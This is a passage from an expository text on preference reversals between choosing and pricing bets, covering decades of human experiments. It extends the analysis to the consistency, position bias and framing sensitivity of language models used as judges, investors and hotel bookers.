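The two versions of the disease problem describe the programmes differently but ask for the same kind of answer. Preferences can also reverse when the descriptions stay the same and only the form of answer changes. In the best-known case, people choose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other. This seems to violate procedure invariance, the requirement that choosing and pricing produce the same ranking, but cyclic preferences could produce the same answers. Psychologists and economists have argued about the cause since the 1970s. A similar conflict now appears in language models that grade other models' work.

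### The original bets

The bets come in pairs with similar average payouts. One bet (H) offers a high probability of a small win, and the other (L) offers a low probability of a large win. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, discusses a pair that several experimenters used:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Amount to win | Loss otherwise | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 35/36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
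| L | 11/36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

In the 1960s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, and their prices mostly on the amounts they could win. They predicted that some people would choose H but put a higher price on L, and in 1971 they reported three experiments that confirmed this prediction. Two used imaginary money. In the third, people played for points, which the experimenters later converted into sums between 80 cents and $8.

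| Experiment | Chose H, priced L higher | Chose L, priced H higher | Choice and prices agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary money, lowest selling price | 42.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| Imaginary money, highest buying price | 27.1% | 12.7% | 60.2% |
| Real payouts, lowest selling price | 32.1% | 4.8% | 63.1% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the imbalance between the two columns mattered more than the total number of reversals. Their theory predicted the reversals in the first column, and they attributed the rare ones in the second to carelessness or a change of strategy during the experiment. They later found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

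The experiment with real payouts used a selling procedure that gives people a reason to state their true price. The seller names the lowest price she would accept for a bet, and the experimenter then makes a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she plays the bet. Her price affects whether she sells but not how much she receives, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. If the bet is worth $3 to her and she asks for $4, she will miss the chance to sell it when the offer is $3.50.

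The economists David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments in 1979 "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They suspected that people had not thought hard about imaginary money, or that winnings from early bets had changed their attitude to later ones. They paid one group a flat $7. The other group played for real money, but only one randomly selected answer counted, so winnings could not build up. In the flat-fee group, people put a higher price on L in 56% of the cases where they had chosen H. In the group playing for money, they did so in 70%.

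Grether and Plott also wondered whether the word "sell" made people haggle. They asked some participants for the exact sum they would find just as good as the bet, and found about as many reversals as before. Other economists then tried larger stakes, practice rounds and telling people the average payout of each bet. Some of these changes made reversals less common, but none came close to eliminating them.

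### Two explanations for the same answers

Suppose someone prices L at $5 and H at $3, but chooses H over L. If we take her prices at face value, she prefers L to $4 and $4 to H. These preferences and her choice of H over L form a cycle.

That conclusion assumes that her prices and her choices express the same preferences. She may rank H above L when she chooses and L above H when she prices. She would then have a transitive ranking in each framing but violate procedure invariance. Her answers fit both explanations because neither framing can produce a cycle on its own. Her prices always put the bets in order, and she makes only one choice.

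The distinction mattered to economists because some theories of choice, such as those based on regret, allow cycles but keep invariance. In 1983, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed that such a theory could explain the reversals.

Another, technical explanation required neither cycles nor different preferences for choosing and pricing. Because the offer is random, naming a price amounts to choosing among complicated gambles. Naming the true price is the best strategy only for someone who satisfies a condition closely related to cancellation, the rule that a chooser should ignore outcomes her options have in common. Many people violate that condition, and someone who does could have a stable, transitive ranking of the bets and still state prices in the wrong order.

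### The cash-sum test

In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman published a test that distinguishes these explanations. People chose between H and L and priced both bets, as before. They also chose between each bet and a sum of cash, X, which the researchers had fixed in advance. The test uses the people who chose H over L but priced L above X and H below X.

Let X be $4 for the person who priced L at $5 and H at $3. She can answer the two new questions in four ways. The table shows how often each pattern of answers occurred in the researchers' second experiment, which used a payment after a short delay in place of H and a larger payment after a long delay in place of L.

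| L or X? | H or X? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals (104 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | X | Her choices form a cycle | 15% |
| X | X | She overpriced L | 55% |
| L | H | She underpriced H | 12% |
| X | H | She overpriced L and underpriced H | 18% |

In the first row, she chooses H over L, L over X, and X over H. All three are choices, so the cycle occurs within one framing and no pricing error is needed to explain it. In every other row, her three choices are transitive and at least one of them contradicts a price. For example, someone who prices L at $5 and then chooses $4 over it has asked for more than L is worth to her, judging by her choices.

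The results for bets were similar. Cycles accounted for no more than 10% of the reversals, and overpricing L alone accounted for nearly two-thirds. The remaining quarter or so involved underpricing H, with or without overpricing L. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) describes how the researchers dealt with the problem of the random offer. Participants knew that they would play the bet they had priced higher if the experimenters picked the pricing task, and the bet they had chosen if the experimenters picked the choice task. Reversals still occurred, even though nobody sold a bet and the prices served only to rank them.

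The share of cycles is lower than random answers would produce, since coin tosses would give the first pattern a quarter of the time. Occasional mistakes could also explain many of the cycles. A person who prefers X to both bets but answers one question in ten wrongly will appear to prefer L to X and X to H 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9).

### Scale compatibility

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed the overpricing to scale compatibility, the idea that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as their answer. The price and the prize are both in dollars, so the $16 prize strongly influences the price people give L. Choosing a bet does not require an answer in dollars, so the prize gets less weight.

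Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested that people price a bet by starting with the amount to win and adjusting it downwards for the chance of losing, but do not adjust far enough because converting probabilities into money takes effort. Suppose someone covers 80% of the distance from the prize to the average payout. She will price H at $3.89, only 3 cents too high, because the $4 prize was already close to the average. She will price L at $6.28, which is $2.43 too high.

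The second experiment of 1990 tested this idea beyond gambling, using delayed payments. If people overweight money when they answer in money, they should put too high a cash value on a large payment in the distant future, and they did. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports the same pattern in newer experiments. Most people's choices favoured the safer lottery or the earlier payment, but on average they put higher values on the riskier lottery and the later payment.

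If matching units cause the reversals, reversals should be less common when people answer in probabilities. Collins and James tested this with 60 people, who made 90 decisions each. In one part of the experiment, people priced bets in the usual way, such as a 70% chance of $12 and a 25% chance of $40. In another, they started with a sum of cash and named the lowest chance of winning they would accept in exchange for it. The experimenters later offered them a choice between bets based on those answers. A reversal occurred when someone chose the bet she had treated as worth less.

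People reversed their preferences in 48% of the comparisons when they answered with cash prices and in 27% when they answered with probabilities. Half of the participants reversed on at least three of the five pairs of bets when using cash prices, compared with a sixth when using probabilities.

Collins and James attribute the remaining reversals to random variation in people's answers. They fitted a model in which each person has one set of preferences but answers with some randomness, and compared its predictions with the results:

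| Form of answer | Type of reversal | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Chose H, valued L higher | 21% | 45% |
| Cash | Chose L, valued H higher | 20% | 3% |
| Probability | Chose H, valued L higher | 23% | 17% |
| Probability | Chose L, valued H higher | 10% | 10% |

Nearly all the cash reversals went in one direction, whereas randomness alone predicts a roughly even split. With probabilities, randomness alone accounts for the number of reversals, and even predicts slightly too many. This supports scale compatibility as the reason for the lopsided pattern. It does not rule out other explanations, because participants gave up a bet for cash in one procedure and cash for a bet in the other.

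People who reversed less often were not more careful in other respects. Each method included two questions with an obvious right answer, such as the price of a guaranteed $12. With cash answers, 17% of people got both wrong by more than a cent. With probabilities, 30% got both wrong by more than a percentage point, even though these answers agreed better with their choices. Collins and James also estimated how cautious each person was, separately for choices, cash prices and probabilities, and found no correlation between any two of the estimates. People who were more erratic in one task did tend to be more erratic in the others.

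### Evidence for cycles

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's conclusion about cycles became standard, but Li and Loomes dispute it for choices over time in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (2022). They took one of the 1990 pairs, changed the currency to pounds, and had people compare £1,600 in a year and a half with £2,500 in five years. The payments were hypothetical, and each participant received a flat £4. Li and Loomes repeated every question four times, with unrelated tasks in between, to allow for people changing their minds.

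People also chose between each payment and each of 11 sums of immediate cash, from £400 to £1,400. Li and Loomes counted how often each person took the cash to estimate the sum at which she would be equally likely to choose either. They compared this estimated cash value with the one she stated directly.

| | £1,600 in 1.5 years | £2,500 in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average value inferred from choices | £879 | £892 |
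| Average value stated directly | £1,245 | £1,500 |

The main analysis covered 102 people, 70 of whom chose the sooner payment at least three times out of four. The familiar reversal appeared in 47 people, who usually chose the sooner payment but stated a higher value for the later one. Only one person did the opposite.

When Li and Loomes replaced the stated values with values inferred from choices, the reversals should have disappeared, because all the answers were now choices. But 38 people still showed the usual reversal, and 2 showed the opposite. When the researchers ignored differences of £25 or less, the numbers were 29 and 1.

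These reversals violate weak stochastic transitivity. If a cash sum lies between the person's inferred values for the two payments, she chooses the later payment over the cash at least half the time, and the cash over the sooner payment at least half the time. Transitivity then requires her to choose the later payment over the sooner one at least half the time, but she usually chooses the sooner one.

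As the example of Jim's adviser showed, a mixture of transitive rankings can also produce a majority cycle. That explanation is harder to apply to someone who always prefers the sooner payment to the later one. Whenever she ranks the later payment above a sum of cash, she must also rank the sooner payment above that sum, so her choices could not imply a higher value for the later payment. Of the 38 people, 26 chose the sooner payment all four times. But four choices are too few to show that someone always prefers it, because a person who picks the later payment one time in five still has a 41% chance of picking the sooner one all four times.

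Li and Loomes give two reasons why the 1990 test found so few cycles. It used only reversals in which the fixed sum X happened to fall between the two prices. In the experiment on delayed payments, that left 104 of 296 reversals. It also checked for cycles at the wrong sums. Suppose someone chooses a sooner payment over a later one. Her choices between each payment and cash imply that she values the later payment at £925 and the sooner one at £875, but she states values of £1,250 and £1,150. Her reversal counts in the test only if X lies between the stated values, for example at £1,200. She will take £1,200 over either payment, so her reversal will be classified as overpricing of the later one. If X were £900, she would choose the later payment over the cash and the cash over the sooner payment, which would form a cycle with her choice of the sooner payment over the later one.

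The same design could not detect overpricing of the sooner payment. The test includes only people who priced that payment below X, so choosing X over it agrees with their price. Li and Loomes found that 84 of the 102 people stated a higher value for the sooner payment than their choices implied, and 94 did so for the later one. This fits the idea that people start from the amount of money and adjust too little, which would make both prices too high. The underpricing reported in 1990 is harder to reconcile with that idea.

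Li and Loomes agree that pricing and choosing produce different values, but think that cycles contribute much more to the reversals than the 1990 results suggested. Their evidence concerns one pair of imaginary payments. Loomes and another colleague had earlier used a similar design with bets and found that intransitive choice was not the main cause of the reversals.

Calling a delayed payment "overpriced" also assumes that choices are the right measure of its value, which may be a mistake. The average values inferred from choices imply that people would want an annual return of 49% to wait for the sooner payment and 23% for the later one. The stated values imply 18% and 11%, which are closer to the returns in ordinary economic life. Li and Loomes suggest that people may be undervaluing delayed payments when they choose, rather than overvaluing them when they name a price.

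### Stable preferences with unequal noise

More recently, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, question whether the usual comparison reveals unstable preferences at all. They point out that researchers normally expect the same share of people to favour the safer option in choices and in prices. This is reasonable if both kinds of answer are equally noisy, but they may not be.

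Suppose everyone slightly prefers L to H and never changes that preference. They price L higher 90% of the time, but their choices are noisier, and they choose L only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, 36% of people will choose H and price L higher (0.4 × 0.9), and 6% will do the opposite (0.6 × 0.1). These figures are close to those from the 1971 experiment with real payouts, although nobody in the example has cyclic preferences or different preferences for choosing and pricing. A lopsided pattern of reversals is therefore weaker evidence than Lichtenstein and Slovic believed.

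If a person's errors are as likely to raise an option's value as to lower it, noise of this kind can move her probability of favouring L towards one half but not past it. The same holds for a group, given some further assumptions about how preferences vary in the population. In that case, noise around stable preferences cannot explain a majority choosing H while a majority prices L higher.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments. In 72% of them, more people favored the safer option when choosing than when pricing. But the researchers could reject stable preferences in only 20%, and in only 3% when they dropped the further assumptions. They acknowledge that the test is not very powerful. Percentages for a whole group can be explained in many different ways, as in the disease problem.

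The researchers had more informative data from 424 other experiments, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. The experiments fell into 84 groups, each based on the same valuation task. The researchers assumed that preferences and errors both follow a bell curve, which let them estimate the average value implied by each method. In about 80% of the groups, they rejected the hypothesis that the two averages were equal, but the differences had no consistent direction. Choices tended to be more cautious than valuations when people compared cash with a two-outcome lottery, and less cautious when the lottery had three outcomes.

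These results show a violation of procedure invariance more clearly than they support the usual account of its direction. The statistical assumptions are questionable because the valuations were not symmetrically distributed. The results are also not strong evidence against scale compatibility, because the valuations came from price lists, in which people choose repeatedly between a lottery and increasing amounts of money. Li and Loomes found that similar lists produced values close to those from separate choices and far below the ones people stated directly, so filling in a price list may be more like choosing than pricing.

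### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers. The judge may score each answer, usually from 1 to 5, or compare two answers and pick the better one. Scoring resembles pricing a bet, and comparing resembles choosing between two bets. A judge can score answer x above answer y and still pick y when it compares them.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured such conflicts separately from failures of transitivity. They collected answers to 580 questions from two standard benchmarks and calculated two rates:

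- Conflict rate: the share of pairs in which the scores and the direct comparison disagree. This includes pairs in which one method produces a tie and the other does not.
- Transitivity violation rate: the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one violation. A violation occurs if x beats y and y beats z but x does not beat z, or if x ties with y and y ties with z but x and z do not tie.

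Both definitions are broader than their counterparts in the experiments on bets. Wang and colleagues count a conflict if a judge gives two answers a score of 4 and then prefers one of them, even though the ranking has not reversed. A five-point scale makes such ties likely. The comparisons also produced ties, because each judge compared every pair in both orders and the researchers recorded a tie if the results differed. A position effect could therefore be recorded as a tie and counted as a conflict with the scores. Wang and colleagues found that most of the transitivity violations also came from ties rather than from cycles of strict preferences.

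They then changed both methods. For scores, they had the judge use a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. For comparisons, they added the judge's probabilities for each option across the two orders. Suppose the judge favours x with probability 0.7 and y with probability 0.2 in one order, and x with 0.4 and y with 0.5 in the other. The original method records a tie because each order has a different winner. The new method picks x, by 1.1 to 0.7. The table shows the rates before and after these changes.

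| Judge | Conflict rate, pairs | Transitivity violations, sets of four | Transitivity violations, sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

The violation rates for sets of four and five overstate how often any three answers violate transitivity. A set of four contains four triples and a set of five contains ten, and the whole set counts as a violation if even one triple is intransitive, so each judge looks less consistent in the last column than in the one before it.

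With the original scoring and comparison methods, the largest Llama model violated transitivity in only 7% of sets of four, but its scores and comparisons conflicted in 23% of pairs. The new comparison method removed about three-quarters of the violations in sets of four for every judge, while the new scoring method removed between a fifth and just over a third of the conflicts.

Scores always rank the answers, possibly with ties, so every triple whose comparisons violate transitivity must contain at least one conflict between the comparisons and the scores. A developer who checked only for cycles would miss conflicts in which the comparisons are transitive but rank the answers differently from the scores.

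Another benchmark, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), uses a finer measure of transitivity. It counts the fewest of a judge's preferences that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. A strict cycle among three answers needs one change, and a larger set with several overlapping cycles can need more. The benchmark separately measures how often the judge changes its verdict on a pair when the two answers swap places, which reflects both position effects and random variation.

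Random variation also makes the conflicts between scores and comparisons hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues do not report how often a judge would contradict itself if it scored the same answers twice, or compared them twice in the same order. They also do not divide the conflicts by direction, which Lichtenstein and Slovic did. If a judge tended to give long answers higher scores but prefer short ones in direct comparisons, the conflicts would resemble the reversals over bets. If the conflicts were equally common in both directions for every kind of answer, noise and coarse scores might be enough to explain them.

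## Investment choices by language models

Most of the framing experiments described so far included too few choices to reveal a cycle. Researchers can easily collect more choices with investment problems by changing a price or a rate of return and asking again. Economists have used such problems to check whether a language model's choices fit a single ranking, and whether that ranking stays the same when the wording or order changes.

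### GPT-3.5 and the restated prices

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two assets. For example, each point might return $0.80 in asset A or $0.20 in asset B, with an equal chance that only A or only B would pay out. The model made 25 such decisions with different rates of return. Other versions replaced the assets with money today and money in a month, money for the decision-maker and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

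Each set of 25 decisions received a score on the critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when decisions contradict each other. Suppose an investor has 100 points to spend in each round. In one round, each point buys $1 from A or $0.50 from B, and she takes $20 from A and $40 from B. In another round the rates are swapped, and she takes $40 from A and $20 from B. In each round, she could have bought the other round's combination for 80 points and had 20 left over. Her first decision therefore implies that she prefers the first combination, and her second implies the opposite. The contradiction disappears only if we ignore rejected alternatives that cost 80% of her budget or more, so her score is 0.8.

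A score of 1 means that some stable utility function would produce all the decisions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains the one exception, which involves alternatives that cost exactly the whole budget. The index also covers longer chains of decisions, such as a cycle among three combinations. But with only two goods, any set of decisions that contains a longer cycle also contains two that directly contradict each other. The experiment is therefore a good test of consistency in general but adds little evidence about transitivity in particular.

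GPT-3.5 scored almost perfectly, and higher than a sample of Americans who made the same decisions. Chen and colleagues then restated the prices, so that a return of $0.80 for every point became $1 for every 1.25 points.

| Version | People, original wording | GPT-3.5, original wording | GPT-3.5, restated prices | Restated runs scoring below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 34% |
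| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 48% |
| Self and stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 88% |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 49% |

People also became less consistent when the prices were restated, but in a later summary, *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, Chen and Liu (2025) describe the drop as much smaller than GPT-3.5's.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar wording made the model fall back on the 50–50 split, a phrase common in its training data, but this cannot be the whole explanation. An investor who put 50 points into each asset every time would score exactly 1 for consistency, because her decisions would maximise the product of the two returns. The model lost consistency, so it must have changed its approach between rounds. It may sometimes have misread which deal was better, since a larger number means a better rate in the original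 wording but a worse one in the restated wording. In the version with a stranger, it tended to buy more of whichever asset was more expensive. However, it had correctly answered test questions that required it to convert the restated prices.

GPT-3.5's decisions usually fitted a utility function in the original wording but often fitted none when the prices were restated. This differs from a clean reversal, in which a model would have a different ranking in each wording and score close to 1 both times. Chen and colleagues did not estimate GPT-3.5's preferences under the restated prices because the decisions were too inconsistent for an estimate to mean much.

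GPT-3.5's average scores also fell, to between 0.78 and 0.91, when it had to pick one of 11 ready-made divisions. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated two versions of the task with four newer models. In the investment version, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.000, Qwen2.5 7B 0.980 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.953. Offering a list of 21 divisions made the two small models, Qwen and Llama, less consistent, but not the two large ones. Wang, Yao and colleagues also varied the model's assigned persona and whether it made all 25 decisions at once, but they did not restate the prices.

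Andrews proposes penalising a model during training whenever its score on the index falls below 1, with a separate score for each role and type of decision. This penalty would discourage the erratic choices that GPT-3.5 made. It would not discourage a model from ranking options consistently within each wording but differently between wordings, unless the trainer scored decisions from both wordings together.

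### Portfolios described by return and risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested transitivity more directly and measured the effect of option order separately. They offered twelve models pairs of portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a common measure of risk based on how widely returns vary. The returns ranged from 2% to 18% and the standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven open models, they read the probability of each letter directly from the model. For the five proprietary models, they mostly asked each question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers.

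They calculated six scores, all with a maximum of 1:

- Completeness: the probability that the model answers with one of the letters on offer.
- Monotonicity: how often the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative.
- Continuity: whether the model passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes from worse than another to better.
- Transitivity: how often the model's choices among three portfolios avoid a cycle when a cycle is possible.
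- Reflexivity: whether the model gives the labels A and B equal probability when both describe the same portfolio.
- Independence: whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when the list gains a third that is worse than both.

Buchanan and Foster scored transitivity using only sets of three options in which the first two comparisons form a chain, such as a over b and b over c. The score is the share of these sets in which the third comparison agrees with the chain. Every cycle contains such a chain, but only two of the six transitive patterns do, so a model that chose at random would score 0.5.

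The reflexivity score is 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)), where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two letters. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% scores 0.8, while one that picks A 99% of the time scores 0.02.

| Model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
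| GPT-4o Mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

All twelve models scored 1.000 for monotonicity and continuity. Buchanan and Foster give 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but their own table shows that Claude 4.5 Haiku formed a cycle in about one chain in seven. About a third of the comparisons are very easy because one portfolio has both a higher return and lower risk, and none of the open models chose the worse one.

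Transitivity and reflexivity measure different things. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's preferences had no cycles, yet it almost always preferred one of two identical portfolios because of its label or place in the list. The correlation between the reflexivity and independence scores is only about 0.24, and Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite show opposite patterns, although Buchanan and Foster say that the two scores rise and fall together.

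### Correcting for position

Asking each question in both orders makes it possible to separate a preference between portfolios from a position effect. The calculation uses the log-odds gap, log(P(A)/P(B)), which is zero when the letters are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. Suppose a model's preference for portfolio x over portfolio y adds u to the gap, and being listed first as option A adds p.

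- When x is option A, the gap is u + p.
- When y is option A, the gap is −u + p.

The value u is half the difference between these gaps, and p is half their sum. If u is 0.5 and p is 2, the gaps are 2.5 and 1.5, so the model picks the portfolio listed first 92% of the time in one order and 82% in the other. With the position effect removed, the gap is 0.5, which corresponds to picking x 62% of the time. A user who asks the question only once will not see this corrected preference.

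The position effect can differ from pair to pair, but it must be equally strong in both orders of the same pair. If it is p₁ in the first order and p₂ in the second, half the difference is u + (p₁ − p₂)/2, so the supposed preference includes some of the position effect.

Buchanan and Foster scored transitivity after making this correction, so a score of 1.000 does not mean that the model's answers were transitive within each order. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If the questions list a before b, b before c, and a before c, the model ranks a over b over c. Swapping every pair produces the opposite ranking, a full reversal like those found in some experiments on moral questions. But if the third question lists c before a, the model's answers form a cycle in both orders. The corrected gaps could be perfectly transitive in both cases, provided the model had a slight preference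 that position did not completely hide.

Reflexivity measures the part that the correction removes. When the portfolios are identical, u is zero and only p remains.

### When position decides the choice

Buchanan and Foster argue that position bias has no economic consequence when it determines only the choice between identical portfolios, because the client gets the same investment either way. Their more detailed results show that it also determines the choice between different portfolios when the model has no strong preference. The table shows how often the seven open models picked the same position in both orders, and so reversed their choice of portfolio.

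| Type of pair | Choice reversed when the order changed |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return, the other lower risk | 14% |
| Designed to be about equally good | 42% |

These figures support the view that position matters mainly when a model is close to indifferent. On the middle type of pair, individual models reversed between 4% and 20% of the time. A model may also be close to indifferent when its client is not. Someone about to retire could care a great deal whether the model picks the safer portfolio, even if the model's preference is so weak that the order of the list decides its choice.

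Shopping choices show a similar pattern. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a model shown pictures of two products side by side chose the first every time their prices were equal. This bias weakened as the price difference grew.

When Buchanan and Foster had four of the open models reason in writing before choosing, the effect of an option's position grew in all four, although in one it switched to favoring the second option. The models' preferences also became stronger, so part of the increase could reflect more decisive answers, but the position effect grew faster than the preferences did. Without reasoning, being listed first influenced Llama 3.1 8B's choices about as much as 4.5 percentage points of extra return. With reasoning, the figure rose to about 14 points.

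### Rewording the portfolio question

Buchanan and Foster also tested the seven open models with two rewordings. One reduced the question to a list, with entries such as "expected return = 8%". The other used neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". Both kept every number and added no information, so they are pure redescriptions.

To see whether the rewordings changed the models' rankings or only the strength of their preferences, we need the formula that Buchanan and Foster fitted to the choices. It gives each portfolio the value

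V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The larger β is, the more return the model will give up to avoid risk. Multiplying the difference between two values by another number, κ, gives the corrected log-odds gap. A change in κ makes preferences stronger or weaker but leaves every ranking alone, while a change in β can reverse the ranking of two portfolios if one offers more return and the other less risk.

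| Model | β, original wording | β, compact list | β, neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |

Gemma 4 and the smaller Qwen model hardly changed. Ministral was the most cautious of all twelve models in the original wording but unremarkable in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B changed the most. Its β fell by a factor of 60 in the compact list, whereas the most and least cautious of the twelve models differed by less than a factor of four in the original wording.

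A change that large is enough to turn a whole ranking upside down. Here are the values that the formula gives for Llama 3.1 8B and three portfolios:

| Portfolio | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% return, 15% standard deviation | 5.4 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 12% return, 30% standard deviation | 2.5 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| 15% return, 40% standard deviation | −1.6 | 14.7 | 4.5 |

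The safest portfolio ranks first in the original wording and last in the compact list, and the order is transitive in both. These rankings are the formula's predictions rather than observed choices, but the formula accounts for about 89% of the variation in the model's corrected gaps in each of the two wordings. The predicted preferences are also weak. With its values of κ, the model would choose the safest portfolio over the riskiest 57% of the time in the original wording and 47% of the time in the compact list.

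Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering of portfolios stays relatively stable across wordings, while the strength of its preferences changes. The ordering did hold for the easy pairs, where every model favoured the clearly better portfolio in all three wordings. On pairs that trade return against risk, however, the estimates imply that some rankings changed. Such changes are hard to detect from the transitivity scores, which ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 across the three wordings. Llama 3.1 8B scored a perfect 1.000 in the compact list, the wording in which its attitude to risk differed most.

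### Training a model to treat labels alike

Training can change a model's position effect. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with a chosen value of β, one almost indifferent to risk (0.0001) and the other more cautious (0.0045). For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the log-odds gap that the formula required and adjusted the model to bring its own gap closer to it. They also penalised the model for favouring either label when the portfolios were identical, and for gaps that did not change sign when the portfolios swapped places.

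| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | β measured afterwards | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0091 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Trained towards 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.948 |
| Trained towards 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 0.958 | 0.987 | 0.800 |

Both copies learned the intended attitude to risk, applied it to pairs that were not in their training data, and came close to treating identical portfolios alike. But the more cautious copy became slightly less transitive than the original model, with cycles in 5 of 120 chains.

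An earlier training method, without the penalties for inconsistency, produced a cautious copy with almost no cycles (a transitivity score of 0.999) but a much lower independence score (0.587). Adding the penalties raised independence to 0.800 but lowered transitivity to 0.958. For the copy that was almost indifferent to risk, reflexivity was only 0.606 under the earlier method. The later run for that copy also used more training examples and a different scale for the gaps, so the penalties may not explain all of the improvement.

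Llama 3.1 8B was an easy case because it already had the highest reflexivity of the twelve models. Buchanan and Foster also ran the rewording tests only on untrained models, so their results do not show whether the trained copies would keep their new attitude to risk in the compact list, where the original model lost most of its caution.

### Hotel bookings in several formats

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) studied a similar trade-off in hotel bookings, between price and quality rather than risk and return. He gave 28 models 3,600 choices based on 179 real hotels in New York, and presented each choice in two orders. Five models picked the hotel listed first 88% to 100% of the time, so he did not estimate their preferences.

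One of the five was Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had chosen most evenly between identical portfolios. Kireyev had set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which can turn a slight preference into the same choice on every trial. But Llama still chose the first hotel 89% of the time when he allowed some randomness. A small position effect in one task therefore doesn't guarantee a small one in another.

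For the other 23 models, Kireyev estimated how strongly price and guest reviews affected each choice. A model that chooses more decisively has larger estimates for both, so he divided the review estimate by the price estimate to measure how much weight the model gave reviews relative to price. For a $250 room, this ratio shows how many dollars the model would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review scale. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the amount ranged from $68 to $1,071.

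Kireyev then changed the format for six models. He presented the hotels as structured data records, moved the price to the top of each description, asked the model to book for a value-conscious client, or let it reason before answering. He concludes that format affects how sharply a model chooses, "not which way it leans". Higher prices still made a hotel less attractive in nearly every case, and better reviews made it more attractive in every case. Models that valued quality more than others did in the original format also tended to do so in the new ones.

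This kind of stability leaves room for reversals between particular hotels. Take a $200 hotel with a review score of 8 and a $280 hotel with a score of 9, identical in every other respect. Kireyev's estimates for one model, Gemma 2 9B, imply the following choices:

| Format | Value of one review point | Probability of choosing the $280 hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $70 | 42% |
| Structured data records | $43 | 23% |
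| Price listed first | $98 | 55% |
| Value-conscious client | $215 | 74% |
| Reasoning before answering | $37 | 41% |

The model prefers low prices and good reviews in all five formats, but it favours the cheaper hotel in three and the more expensive one in the other two. Mentioning a value-conscious client tells the model something new about what the client wants, so a different choice may be reasonable. Moving the price to the top of the description adds no information, but it also changes which hotel the model is more likely to book.

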